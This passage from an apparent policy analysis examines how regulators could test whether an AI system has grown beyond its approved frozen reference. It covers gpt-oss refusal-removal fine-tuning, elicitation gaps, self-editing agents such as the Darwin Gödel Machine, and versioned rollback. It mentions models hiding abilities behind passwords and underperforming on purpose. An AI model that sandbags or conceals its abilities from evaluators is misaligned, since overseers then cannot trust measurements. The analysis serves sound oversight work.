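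The best policy against decline is not the best one against growth, because a limit on how far a system may exceed the approved version requires a comparison only with the frozen copy of that version. If a system loses 6 points and then gains 7, it is only 1 point better than the approved version, but a comparison with every earlier version would count the whole 7 points as growth. Similarly, Thomson regained most of the factuality that Snowdon had lost but still scored below the original Qwen model. Comparisons with recent versions could still provide a warning that a system is changing unusually fast.

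BABR would be a particularly poor model for a limit on growth. It permits more bad approvals once the software has demonstrably improved, which makes sense if improvement is the goal. In a breach test, the same allowance would loosen the rule just as the system became more capable.

### The reference gets old

The frozen copy does not adapt to changes in medicine. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, which describes a research project with the University of California San Francisco, notes that medical algorithms become less accurate as clinical practice changes and new diseases such as COVID-19 appear. Makers therefore have to update them regularly just to maintain their accuracy.

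This maintenance could register as growth in a breach test. Suppose a system and its frozen copy both score 60% at approval. Two years later, the copy scores 56% on current cases and the updated system still scores 60%. The capability delta is 4 points, twice the limit in the example above, though the system performs no better than it did at approval. The same problem could arise in testing coding agents when programming tools change. Testers could also run both versions on the original questions. If the two score the same, the gap on current cases probably comes from the copy being out of date.

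That check relies on old questions, which the updated system may have seen. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it from repeated results. Feng and colleagues test each proposed version only on data collected after the maker proposed it, so the version can't have trained on that data. Hospitals see new patients every day, so this is practical for many devices, though for a cancer test the diagnosis may take months or years. For a skill such as cyberattack, somebody has to write the new tasks. The FDA's project with the university is also developing ways to reuse one central set of test data, since a new set for every minor update may be impractical.

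### Replacing the reference

An overseer may eventually want to freeze a newer version as the reference. This is reasonable if a full assessment has found the stronger system safe. But the measured gain then resets to zero, and small changes can begin to add up again.

US device law has a partial safeguard against this. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan, so changes don't become part of the reference merely because the plan allowed them.

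If a company files a later application and the FDA clears a version that includes the permitted changes, that version can itself serve as a predicate. The agency says it does not intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate, though it does need to understand how the device now performs. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, advise companies to consider when to submit later applications so that an updated device can become a predicate. This is ordinary legal advice, but an AI developer under a limit on capability growth would have the same incentive to seek a new approval whenever it had nearly used up its allowance.

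Suppose an AI developer's system gains just under 2 points a year and gets a new reference every year. After five years it has gained almost 10 points without a breach. That may be acceptable if each assessment considered everything the system could do. If the assessors only checked whether it was close to the last approved version, they repeated the mistake of the Reset policy. A simple safeguard is to keep the first frozen copy as well and set a larger limit on the total gain from it. If that limit were 6 points, the system would breach it in the fourth year. An overseer also needs a way to withdraw approval from a reference. Under the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, a model can lose its status as a safe reference.

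### What better statistics can repair

BAC and BABR rely partly on group-sequential tests, which let testers examine the data at several planned points without raising the overall error rate. With a total error rate of 5% and four looks, one common method allows roughly 2% at each look. That is more than a quarter of 5% because each look includes the earlier data, so the errors overlap. A breach test could use the same method to stop early when a gain was obvious, which would also partly address the problem of false alarms from repeated tests.

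Gatekeeping is a way to test an update against several references. Testers make the comparisons in a fixed order and stop at the first one the update fails. Each comparison can use the full 5% error rate, because a bad update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Feng and colleagues use gatekeeping because another version may be approved while testers are still collecting data on a proposed update. Under a simpler design, testers would have compared the update only with older versions and could not approve it. Gatekeeping adds a comparison with the newly approved version. In a breach test, it would help an overseer who adopted a new reference partway through but wanted to keep the original too, as long as the operator had to show that the gain was within both limits.

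Neither method can control errors forever without blocking useful updates. In BAC, each test uses up some of the permitted error, which becomes available again when the test leaves the 15-step window. If the window never ended, the permitted error would run low and later improvements would have little chance of approval. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could instead carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. For a growth limit, those reviews would be natural times to consider a new reference.

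The guarantees also depend on a stable population and data source. Feng and colleagues distinguish cases by how much changes:

- If the patients and their data stay roughly the same, the error rates should be close to the promised ones.
- If patients change but the same updates remain acceptable, ordinary group-sequential tests make too many errors. Testers can instead analyse each period separately and combine the results.
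- If an update can be acceptable in one period and unacceptable in the next, past data are a poor guide and even the meaning of a bad approval becomes unclear.

They therefore recommend tracking how all proposed versions perform over time to see whether their ranking stays reasonably constant. They also consider only software whose predictions don't affect the outcome being predicted. An AI agent that acts on its surroundings would often break that condition if the test used data from its daily work.

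Testers of general-purpose AI can keep the test population stable by reusing one private set of questions, but each reuse makes the set less trustworthy. New questions reduce the danger of leaks but may be easier or harder than the old ones. The frozen copy can help testers notice this. Because the copy has not changed, the test has changed if the copy's score on a new batch written to the same specification moves by more than chance would explain. A shift in difficulty that affected both versions equally would cancel out of the capability delta, but one that favoured the system with more recent information would not.

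## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss: how elicitation changes the measured gain

A frozen copy can have abilities that an ordinary test run does not bring out. If the adapted system later shows those abilities without help, its score rises even though it has learned little. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and modify, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Before releasing the models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to find out what an attacker could get from it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for biology and cybersecurity.

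Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but an attacker can remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had the expertise to retrain one and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. In the terms of a breach test, the released model was the reference and the retrained versions were adapted systems. But the team wanted to find the model's maximum capability, whereas a breach test enforces a limit on growth.

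### Scores before and after retraining

The table shows results in percent for three of the biology tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The long-form questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model must find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses procedures that scientists had followed themselves and that are not online.

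| Model | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss without refusals | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with a web browser | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with extra biology training | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, without refusals, with a browser | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
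| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. Removing the refusals raised the score to 62.5%, and the browser and biology training together added another 9 points. On the other two tests, where refusals were not a problem, the whole process added only 1.7 and 2.7 points. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and a gain of 1.7 points could easily be chance.

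On a fourth test, which covered practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, the retrained model beat o3 by one point. This was the only in-house biology test on which it did better than o3. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average.

The gains in cybersecurity were smaller still. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. Extra training slightly raised the score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the system has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code, but the gain was within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the resulting score 3 points below o3's. The browser contributed little, since the retrained model did not try to use it in 74%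 of attempts.

In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, including o3. Those zeros are now a poor guide to what AI can do. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in 2 of 10. A frozen copy of gpt-oss would leave plenty of room to measure improvement on such a test. But a zero doesn't show whether a system failed at the first step or the last, so an adapted system could improve a lot before its score changed.

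OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework treats a model as significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm. The retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was also below High. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without advancing them much. They also warned that a series of open releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump. Small changes can accumulate across rival developers' models, as they can across one developer's updates.

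METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation was to separate refusals from failures due to lack of skill. Without that separation, a reader could not tell that most of the 71.5-point rise on the long-form questions came from removing refusals. METR also asked what scores would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders can't check the verdict against them.

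### A new ability or better access to an old one

Suppose a deployed copy of gpt-oss had changed in the same way through use, and a regulator wanted its capability delta on the long-form questions. The delta is 71.5 points against the model as released, 9.0 if testers first remove the reference's refusals, and 4.6 if they also give the reference a browser. Some of that 4.6 may be noise. With a breach threshold of 5 points and refusals removed, the copy would be in breach if the reference had no browser, but not if it had one.

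Most of the 71.5 points came from better access to an ability the approved model already had. Results on the other tests support this reading. If removing the refusals had taught the model much biology, its scores on laboratory procedures should also have risen clearly, but they did not.

Testers can separate access from new ability by measuring both versions twice, once in their default state and once with the best elicitation available. In this invented example, the adapted system looks much stronger than the reference until the testers elicit both:

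| | Default score | Fully elicited score | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| Adapted system | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Capability delta | 15 | 2 | |

The apparent gain of 15 points shrinks to 2. The relation between the two deltas is

D(default) = D(elicited) + gap(reference) − gap(adapted),

which here gives 2 + 18 − 5 = 15. The other 13 points reflect a smaller elicitation gap. Perhaps the adapted system has learned to plan its work without a prompt telling it to, while the reference could do the same work but needed the prompt.

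The error can also go the other way:

| | Default score | Fully elicited score | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| Adapted system | 41 | 70 | 29 |
| Capability delta | 1 | 12 | |

In the second example, the score rises by only 1 point under default conditions but by 12 under full elicitation. This could happen if a developer strengthened a system's refusals while the system was becoming more skilled, or if an agent had stored new techniques in its memory but used them only when a prompt called for them. If the threshold were a gain of 5 points, a regulator who looked only at default scores would find a breach only in the first example, while full elicitation would show a breach only in the second.

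Testers don't always need all four scores. If they elicit the adapted system fully and leave the reference in its default state, they will normally overstate the gain, by 18 points in both examples. If the gain is still below the threshold, the system can safely pass. Wallace and colleagues reasoned similarly about the three rival open models, which they had not retrained or given a browser. This setup favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still scored higher was probably more capable. A lead for gpt-oss is harder to interpret. The retrained version was about 7 points ahead of DeepSeek's model on TroubleshootingBench, but that lead might shrink if DeepSeek's model had the same training and tools.

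### What equal effort means

The simplest way to treat two versions equally is to give them identical prompts, tools and time, though a method may suit one version better. For example, if the adapted system has spent a year working with a particular browser, that browser will help it more than the frozen copy. The resulting gain is real for anyone who uses that browser but might disappear with another tool. Testing both versions with a second tool that neither has practised with would show how far the gain extends.

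Testers can instead give each model the same budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, allowing each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. This budget is easy to check, but its size can change the result, just as extra computation shrank Thomson's lead over Qwen.

The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

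1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that all the tasks are equally hard, and that the reference succeeds in 5% of attempts and the adapted system in 8%.

| Attempts per task | Reference solves | Adapted system solves | Capability delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| 12 | 46% | 63% | 17 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | nearly 100% | less than 1 point |

Both versions get the same number of attempts in each row, but only the middle row would breach a 5-point threshold. Real systems often repeat their mistakes, so their scores rise more slowly with added attempts than the table shows. OpenAI counted a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They point out that a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software,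 but hundreds of failed break-ins on a live network would attract attention. A rule could therefore set the number of attempts according to the kind of attack it is meant to prevent.

A third option is for the same engineers to spend the same number of hours on elicitation for each version, which could leave each with a different prompt. They should do this work on practice tasks kept separate from the final test, as in METR's example guidelines (2024). If engineers tried fifty prompts on the test questions and kept the best, part of the improvement would be luck, and whichever version had more tries would benefit more.

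The comparison can be unfair even when engineers spend equal hours on each version, if they use a weak method. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide some abilities unless a prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, showing the model a few examples worked fairly well, and directly altering the model's internal activity was ineffective. Testers using a weak method could therefore miss an ability in one version but find it in the other, where it is easier to detect.

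Fine-tuning poses a different problem because it can teach a skill as well as uncover one. If testers could fine-tune the frozen copy without limit, they could teach it everything the adapted system had learned, and the capability delta would fall towards zero. A rule would therefore need to cap the fine-tuning, or restrict it to removing refusals and teaching the model to use the test's tools. Wallace and colleagues set a good example by reporting a separate score for each stage. A regulator who saw that the delta was 9.0 points after one stage and 4.6 after the next could judge which stages uncovered existing skills and which taught new ones.

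My preferred order of work is practical because engineers can reuse most methods from earlier tests instead of inventing new ones for both versions every time.

Whenever a method helps one version, testers should also try it on the other. This includes any scaffold the adapted system has written for itself. Testers can then use the practice tasks to choose each version's best method for the final test.

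*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that a model may underperform on purpose. The delta is too large if the reference does this and too small if the adapted system does. Dividing elicitation effort differently between the two does not correct the error.

### What evaluators ask for

Current guidance mostly covers measuring one model well, and testers have to extend it to two. Under METR's guidelines, a score should represent the abilities people could probably reach with a plausible amount of further work on the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, checks whether elicitation matches what potential attackers could do. It quotes one policy that ties elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers, but criticises the policy for not specifying those resources or the amount of computation for fine-tuning.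 The European code of practice also requires elicitation.

Several evaluators want developers to publish test conditions along with scores. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends reporting measured capability as a lower bound and disclosing how the testers elicited it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that without those details a claim about a model is only a claim about a test configuration. In a breach test, the record of test conditions made at approval would have to include these details so that later testers could tell which elicitation methods were new.

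Elicitation methods will improve after approval, so the frozen copy's fully elicited score can rise over the years even though its weights stay the same. This is one more reason to run the copy again instead of relying on its old score. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* likewise suggests eliciting a fixed version of a deployment and repeating the evaluation as conditions change.

Evaluators have also become more careful about refusals. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, testers had both the launch candidate and a "railfree" version with no guardrails or learned refusals. Using a railfree version avoids the problems of leaving refused questions out of the score. In another assessment, SecureBio found that two models refused 35–90% of the questions in some tests but did better than a newer model on the rest.

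Suppose a reference model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right, while an adapted model refuses none and gets 60 right. The raw scores show a gain of 30 points. If testers leave out refused questions, the reference scores 75% and the adapted model 60%, an apparent 15-point loss. The reference may have refused the hardest questions, so neither figure reliably measures the change in ability. Comparing the two versions only on the 40 questions both answered might leave out the most dangerous ones, so it is better to get both versions to answer every question.

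### How large the gains can be

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to put gains from different methods on one scale. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. For each technique, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times the training computation would have to be multiplied to produce the same improvement. If a model with a new scaffold did as well as one trained with five times the computation, the gain would be 5.

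Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training computation more than 5-fold, and some more than 20-fold, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. These estimates came from published results, not new experiments. They still illustrate why the European Commission's computation threshold is a weak test for growth, since a modification could be worth several times the original training computation while using far less than a third of it.

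Experiments suggest that the remaining gap depends on how much of this work the developer has already done. METR (2024) tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. PulseAugur's *METR measures GPT-4 post-training enhancements, finding significant capability gains* reports that OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 raised the GPT-4 agents' scores by 26 points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's additional efforts produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

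The cybersecurity results for gpt-oss fit this pattern. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to use tools, and none of the extra elicitation methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than 4 points. In biology, having the model answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help either. But many of the cybersecurity failures came from mundane mistakes, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon, and the team used only basic scaffolds. A better scaffold might fix some of these mistakes and add more than 4 points.

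The gap can be much larger where safeguards hide an ability, as with the long-form biology questions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) compared models with and without their safeguards on dangerous biochemical and cyber tasks. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the difference grew with model size.

METR suggests adding a safety margin to a measured capability to allow for future elicitation. That makes sense when testers compare one model with a fixed limit. In a breach test, adding the same margin to both versions would leave the delta unchanged, so it would not correct a delta that had shrunk from 18 points to 5 or grown to 29. Testers therefore have to elicit both versions.

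### When easier access is itself a danger

An ability can become more dangerous without growing. In the first invented example, an attacker could get a score of 58 from the reference only with expert help, whereas anyone can get 55 from the adapted system by typing a request. If the test measures skill at break-ins, many more people can now carry them out. A regulator who looked only at the 2-point delta would miss this.

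The objection is right about risk, but the system hasn't necessarily improved itself in the sense that a growth limit forbids. How much the risk has changed also depends on who could already use the ability. If the reference's weights are public, a capable attacker could have elicited 58 from the start, and the change mainly helps less skilled people. If the developer keeps the weights private and blocks attempts to bypass the safeguards, even a capable attacker may have been limited to 40.

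What the regulator assessed at approval also matters. If it measured the fully elicited score of 58 and accepted the risk of anyone being able to use that ability, a default score of 55 is within what it approved. If it relied on the default score of 40, or on the ability being hard to reach, the assessment no longer holds and the regulator should repeat it.

A rule could therefore treat a large gain in fully elicited scores as a breach of the growth limit, and require a new risk assessment when the large gain is only in default scores. Testers could also record how much work each version needs to reach a given score. If the reference needs two weeks of expert work to score 55 and the adapted system needs none, the regulator can use that difference as a direct measure of how much easier the ability has become to use.

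## Agents that rewrite their own software while the weights stay fixed

An agent can become much more capable without any training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program and then tests whether the edit helped. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% while its language model stayed the same, so comparing only the weights of the first and last versions would show no change.

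The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues tested changes on a benchmark instead.

### How the agent edits itself

The process starts with one simple agent, which has a command-line tool and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each of 80 rounds then has five steps:

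1. A fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that have high scores and few offspring, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well, it attempts more, up to 200 on SWE-bench or 50 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.
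5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Useful edits included a tool that replaces one piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. The table shows percentage scores for the starting agent, the best agent from the full method, and the best agents from three control conditions.

| Condition | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
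|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The other 11 points of the full method's gain seem to depend on improved agents making further edits, as in recursive self-improvement. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over the 28.0% control is probably not luck. Edits by the starting agent or by improved agents would breach a growth limit of 5 points, so a regulator would need the edit history to tell which had occurred.

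The gain also depends on which tasks the testers use. It was 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search chose the winning agent partly because it happened to do well on those 50 tasks, so a breach test should use tasks that did not guide the agent's edits. The agent developed on SWE-bench did well on such tasks, scoring 28.9% on Polyglot. The agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5%.

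Progress was also uneven. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a breach test on either one could have missed growth that was about to resume.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its tools while working on a task. A stored copy of such an agent would rewrite itself during the test. Testers should probably allow this within a task, since the regulator approved an agent that works this way, and restore the stored copy before the next task.

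### Three agents learn a board game

A higher score doesn't reveal what an agent has learned. To find out, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, had three self-improving agents learn freestyle Gomoku, a board game that a player wins by getting five stones in a row. They call anything that an agent writes from experience and reuses later an artifact. All three agents used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but they produced different artifacts:

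- Reflexion writes a short lesson after each game and reads its lessons before each move.
- Voyager writes small programs called skills, and a script that decides which skill to consult.
- A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code of a playing strategy.

Gomoku suits this kind of test because researchers can replay any position exactly and a program can list the good moves. After the learning phase, Ban and colleagues froze the agents and tested them on 1,876 fixed positions, with and without the artifact. In the control condition, Reflexion had an empty memory, Voyager had its first round of skills and the Darwin Gödel Machine had its starting strategy. The Voyager and Darwin Gödel Machine agents also played 20 games against a program that looks two moves ahead.

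Reflexion's model chooses moves with some randomness, so the team ran the empty-memory control twice with the same setup. On the main set of 1,756 positions, the agent chose different moves in the two runs 46.7% of the time. With the lessons loaded, 59.8% to 78.2% of moves differed from the control. Without the second control run, readers might have attributed all of that difference to the lessons, but more than half of it could be chance.

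The lessons did raise the share of good moves, from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%. But the model often tried to play on occupied points, and its score is the product of two rates:

P(good move) = P(legal move) × P(good move, if legal).

With an empty memory, 49.8% of the agent's moves were legal and 16.0% of those legal moves were good, so 8.0% of all its moves were both legal and good. With one set of lessons, 73.3% were legal and 13.8% of those were good, or 10.1% of all moves. The agent had learned to avoid illegal moves, but its legal moves had not improved. The share of legal moves that were good might have fallen because the extra legal moves came in harder positions. To check this, Ban and colleagues looked at positions where the agent moved legally both with and without lessons. For the two sets of lessons they examined, the agent made slightly fewer good moves in these positions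 with lessons than without.

Ban and colleagues do not count a drop in illegal moves as a new capability. A breach test probably should count it, just as it should count better tool use, but reporting the two rates separately would help a regulator understand the gain.

Voyager appeared to improve much more. It found a good move in 61% of the main positions, compared with 39% using only its first round of skills. But it lost all 20 games. In each game it could have won immediately, but its script checked for the opponent's threats first, so it blocked one threat and lost to another. When the team removed a single attacking skill, the agent won all 20 games. The full agent's games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent games.

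Voyager's capability delta, measured in wins, was zero, but deleting one skill produced an agent that won every time. Testers who want to know the most an adapted system can do should therefore try removing parts as well as adding them.

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the result depended on the measure. The table shows some of the versions in order.

| Version | Good moves on the main positions | Wins in 20 games | Score used to guide edits |
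|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 48.7% | 20 | not reported |
| OB-1 | 78.6% | 0 | 150.4 |
| OB-3 | 70.5% | 19 | 347.0 |
| OB-5 | 64.6% | 9 | 357.8 |
| OB-7 | 63.0% | 0 | 312.6 |

The final version made more good moves than the starting strategy but won no games. Between OB-3 and OB-5, the score that guided the edits rose even though wins fell from 19 to 9, because its formula also rewarded longer games. An overseer therefore shouldn't rely on the score that an agent uses to judge its own edits. Ban and colleagues conclude that OB-3 had gained a real capability, which later versions eroded. But the starting strategy already won every game, so the number of wins could not have shown an improvement.

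These results come from one game, and from versions of the three methods that the team built for that game. In two of the agents, code rather than the model chose the moves during testing. Ban and colleagues expect similar failures in other tasks but haven't tested this.

### What the frozen reference has to contain

Ban and colleagues judge the whole "frozen system", meaning every artifact used in its decisions. A breach test needs to cover at least those artifacts and record how much computation the system may use.

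| Part | What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every model that the system calls | Different models may edit the code and solve the tasks |
| Prompts | System instructions and templates | A new prompt can bring out an old ability |
| Tools | The programs and their versions | A better editing tool helped the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Memory | Notes, lessons and saved examples | Lessons changed many of Reflexion's moves |
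| Code | Skills, scripts and the order of calls | The order of two checks lost Voyager its games |
| Computation budget | Limits on attempts, tokens and time | More attempts can raise a score without new skill |

The four-part description of an agent from Chen and colleagues covers everything in this table except the computation budget. The budget is easy to overlook because it may not be in any file the developer thinks to save. It matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose new code makes several attempts at a task. Testers who cap total computation at the approved level may remove part of the gain, but without a cap they measure what users would get. Reporting both scores would show a regulator how much of the gain comes from extra computation.

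Storing the weights can also be difficult. Zhang and colleagues used models hosted by other companies, and if one of those companies retired its model, nobody could run the reference again. A developer in that position would need the company to promise to keep the model available for as long as the rule applied.

### Swap tests

Once testers have stored all these parts, they can swap one at a time between the reference and the adapted system to measure how much each part contributes to the gain.

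| Version to test | Compare it with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Old model in the new scaffold | The reference | What the new scaffold adds to the old model |
| New model in the old scaffold | The reference | What the new weights add without the new scaffold |
| Adapted system with its new memory removed | The full adapted system | What the new memory adds |
| Adapted system on the approved budget | The same system on its current budget | What extra computation adds |

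The parts of a gain may not add up neatly, because a scaffold can help one model more than another. Zhang and colleagues tried their starting and evolved scaffolds with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as well as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search. These are the SWE-bench scores in percent:

| | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |

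If an operator had replaced both the model and the scaffold, the score would have risen by 39.5 points. Testers who changed the scaffold first would attribute 30.0 points of that gain to the scaffold and 9.5 to the model. Testers who changed the model first would attribute a loss of 1.0 point to the model and a gain of 40.5 to the scaffold. Both calculations are correct, so the testers should publish all four scores. A tester who tried the new model only in the old scaffold would have concluded that it was no better than the old model.

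On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold added 16.5 points with o3-mini, the model used to solve tasks during the search, but only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support that claim much better.

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) swapped models to separate the one that writes a scaffold's updates from the one that uses them. They paired seven models in these two roles on three benchmarks, keeping all weights fixed. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so a saved answer couldn't raise the result.

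Which model wrote the updates made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points, and updates from a model with only 9 billion parameters helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. Gains depended more on which model used the updates. On SWE-bench, with the best of three writers, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus had less room to improve, and Qwen3-32B often failed to open the skill files.

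A regulator therefore can't assume a small model's edits are harmless, since a stronger model might use them well. Testing a new scaffold with an old, weak model could also make the scaffold look less useful than it is for the model in service.

### Model or system as the unit of comparison

Swap tests complicate the principle of equal elicitation, under which testers try any method that helps one version on the other. If the weights haven't changed and testers give the frozen copy all of the adapted system's new software, the two versions become identical and the capability delta is zero. This correctly shows that the approved weights could already support the higher score. But if testers also used the delta to decide whether the rule had been breached, an agent's rewrite of its own software would never count as a breach.

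To enforce a rule against self-improvement, testers should therefore compare the adapted system with the reference running in its original scaffold. For the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, this gives a delta of 30 points. Testers can still improve prompts and remove refusals for both versions, as long as they don't give the reference the software whose effect they are measuring.

European documents also differ on whether to look at the model or the system. In the Joint Research Centre study, Pacchiardi and colleagues write that better prompts, scaffolds, tools and sampling methods "do not directly modify the underlying model", although they may improve its performance. They take the same view of a chatbot's stored memories, which they say only change the model's input. They accept that such memories might count as adapting the *system*, and leave open how far a legal assessment should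 consider the system's other parts.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is broader. It requires developers who sign the code to update their risk report if they have reason to think the report no longer justifies accepting the model's risks. Examples include a material change in what the model can do, including through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (computation used when answering), and a material change in how other software uses the model. The Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

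Pacchiardi and colleagues ask when a modified model legally becomes a new one, while the code deals with when an old risk assessment stops being reliable, so the two documents don't strictly contradict each other. The code formally covers models and not systems, but developers following it have to consider the surrounding software and available computation when they assess a model's risks. The boundary between models and systems is hard to draw in any case because the AI Act never defines "AI model", as Sun and colleagues point out.

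The model is the more practical unit to test because one model may run in thousands of customers' scaffolds, and its developer can't store or test them all. The developer can store one set of weights and test it in the strongest scaffolds available. If those tests already brought out nearly everything the model could do, later changes to its software would add little. But nobody knows in advance which scaffolds will appear. A developer who had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in the starting scaffold would have missed a 30-point gain that the same weights could achieve.

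A rule about self-improvement is better applied to the whole system than to the model alone, because the agent's changes may all be in its software. The model's developer need not be responsible for every breach, since the regulator can hold a customer responsible if a swap test shows that the customer's scaffold accounts for the gain. The AI Act already covers software at the system level for high-risk uses. Its recitals list a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment.

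### Version records and rollback

When an agent edits itself often, evaluators need a record of what happened after approval as well as the frozen reference. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps earlier versions and shows which agent produced each one, so an inspector could trace a gain back to a particular edit. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to control such edits before they take effect. It uses simulated robots with a fixed central agent and skills in separate modules. Each improved module gets a new version, which the operator can replace with an earlier one.

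Under their proposal, a new version is only a candidate until it passes four checks:

- Interface: can the existing software still call the module correctly?
- Policy: do the existing rules still constrain what it does?
- Behaviour: does it act in unexpected or unsafe ways?
- Recovery: can the system still stop it safely or return to the old version?

The candidate runs first in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then in shadow deployment, alongside the active version but without taking control. If it passes, the system activates it and continues to monitor it.

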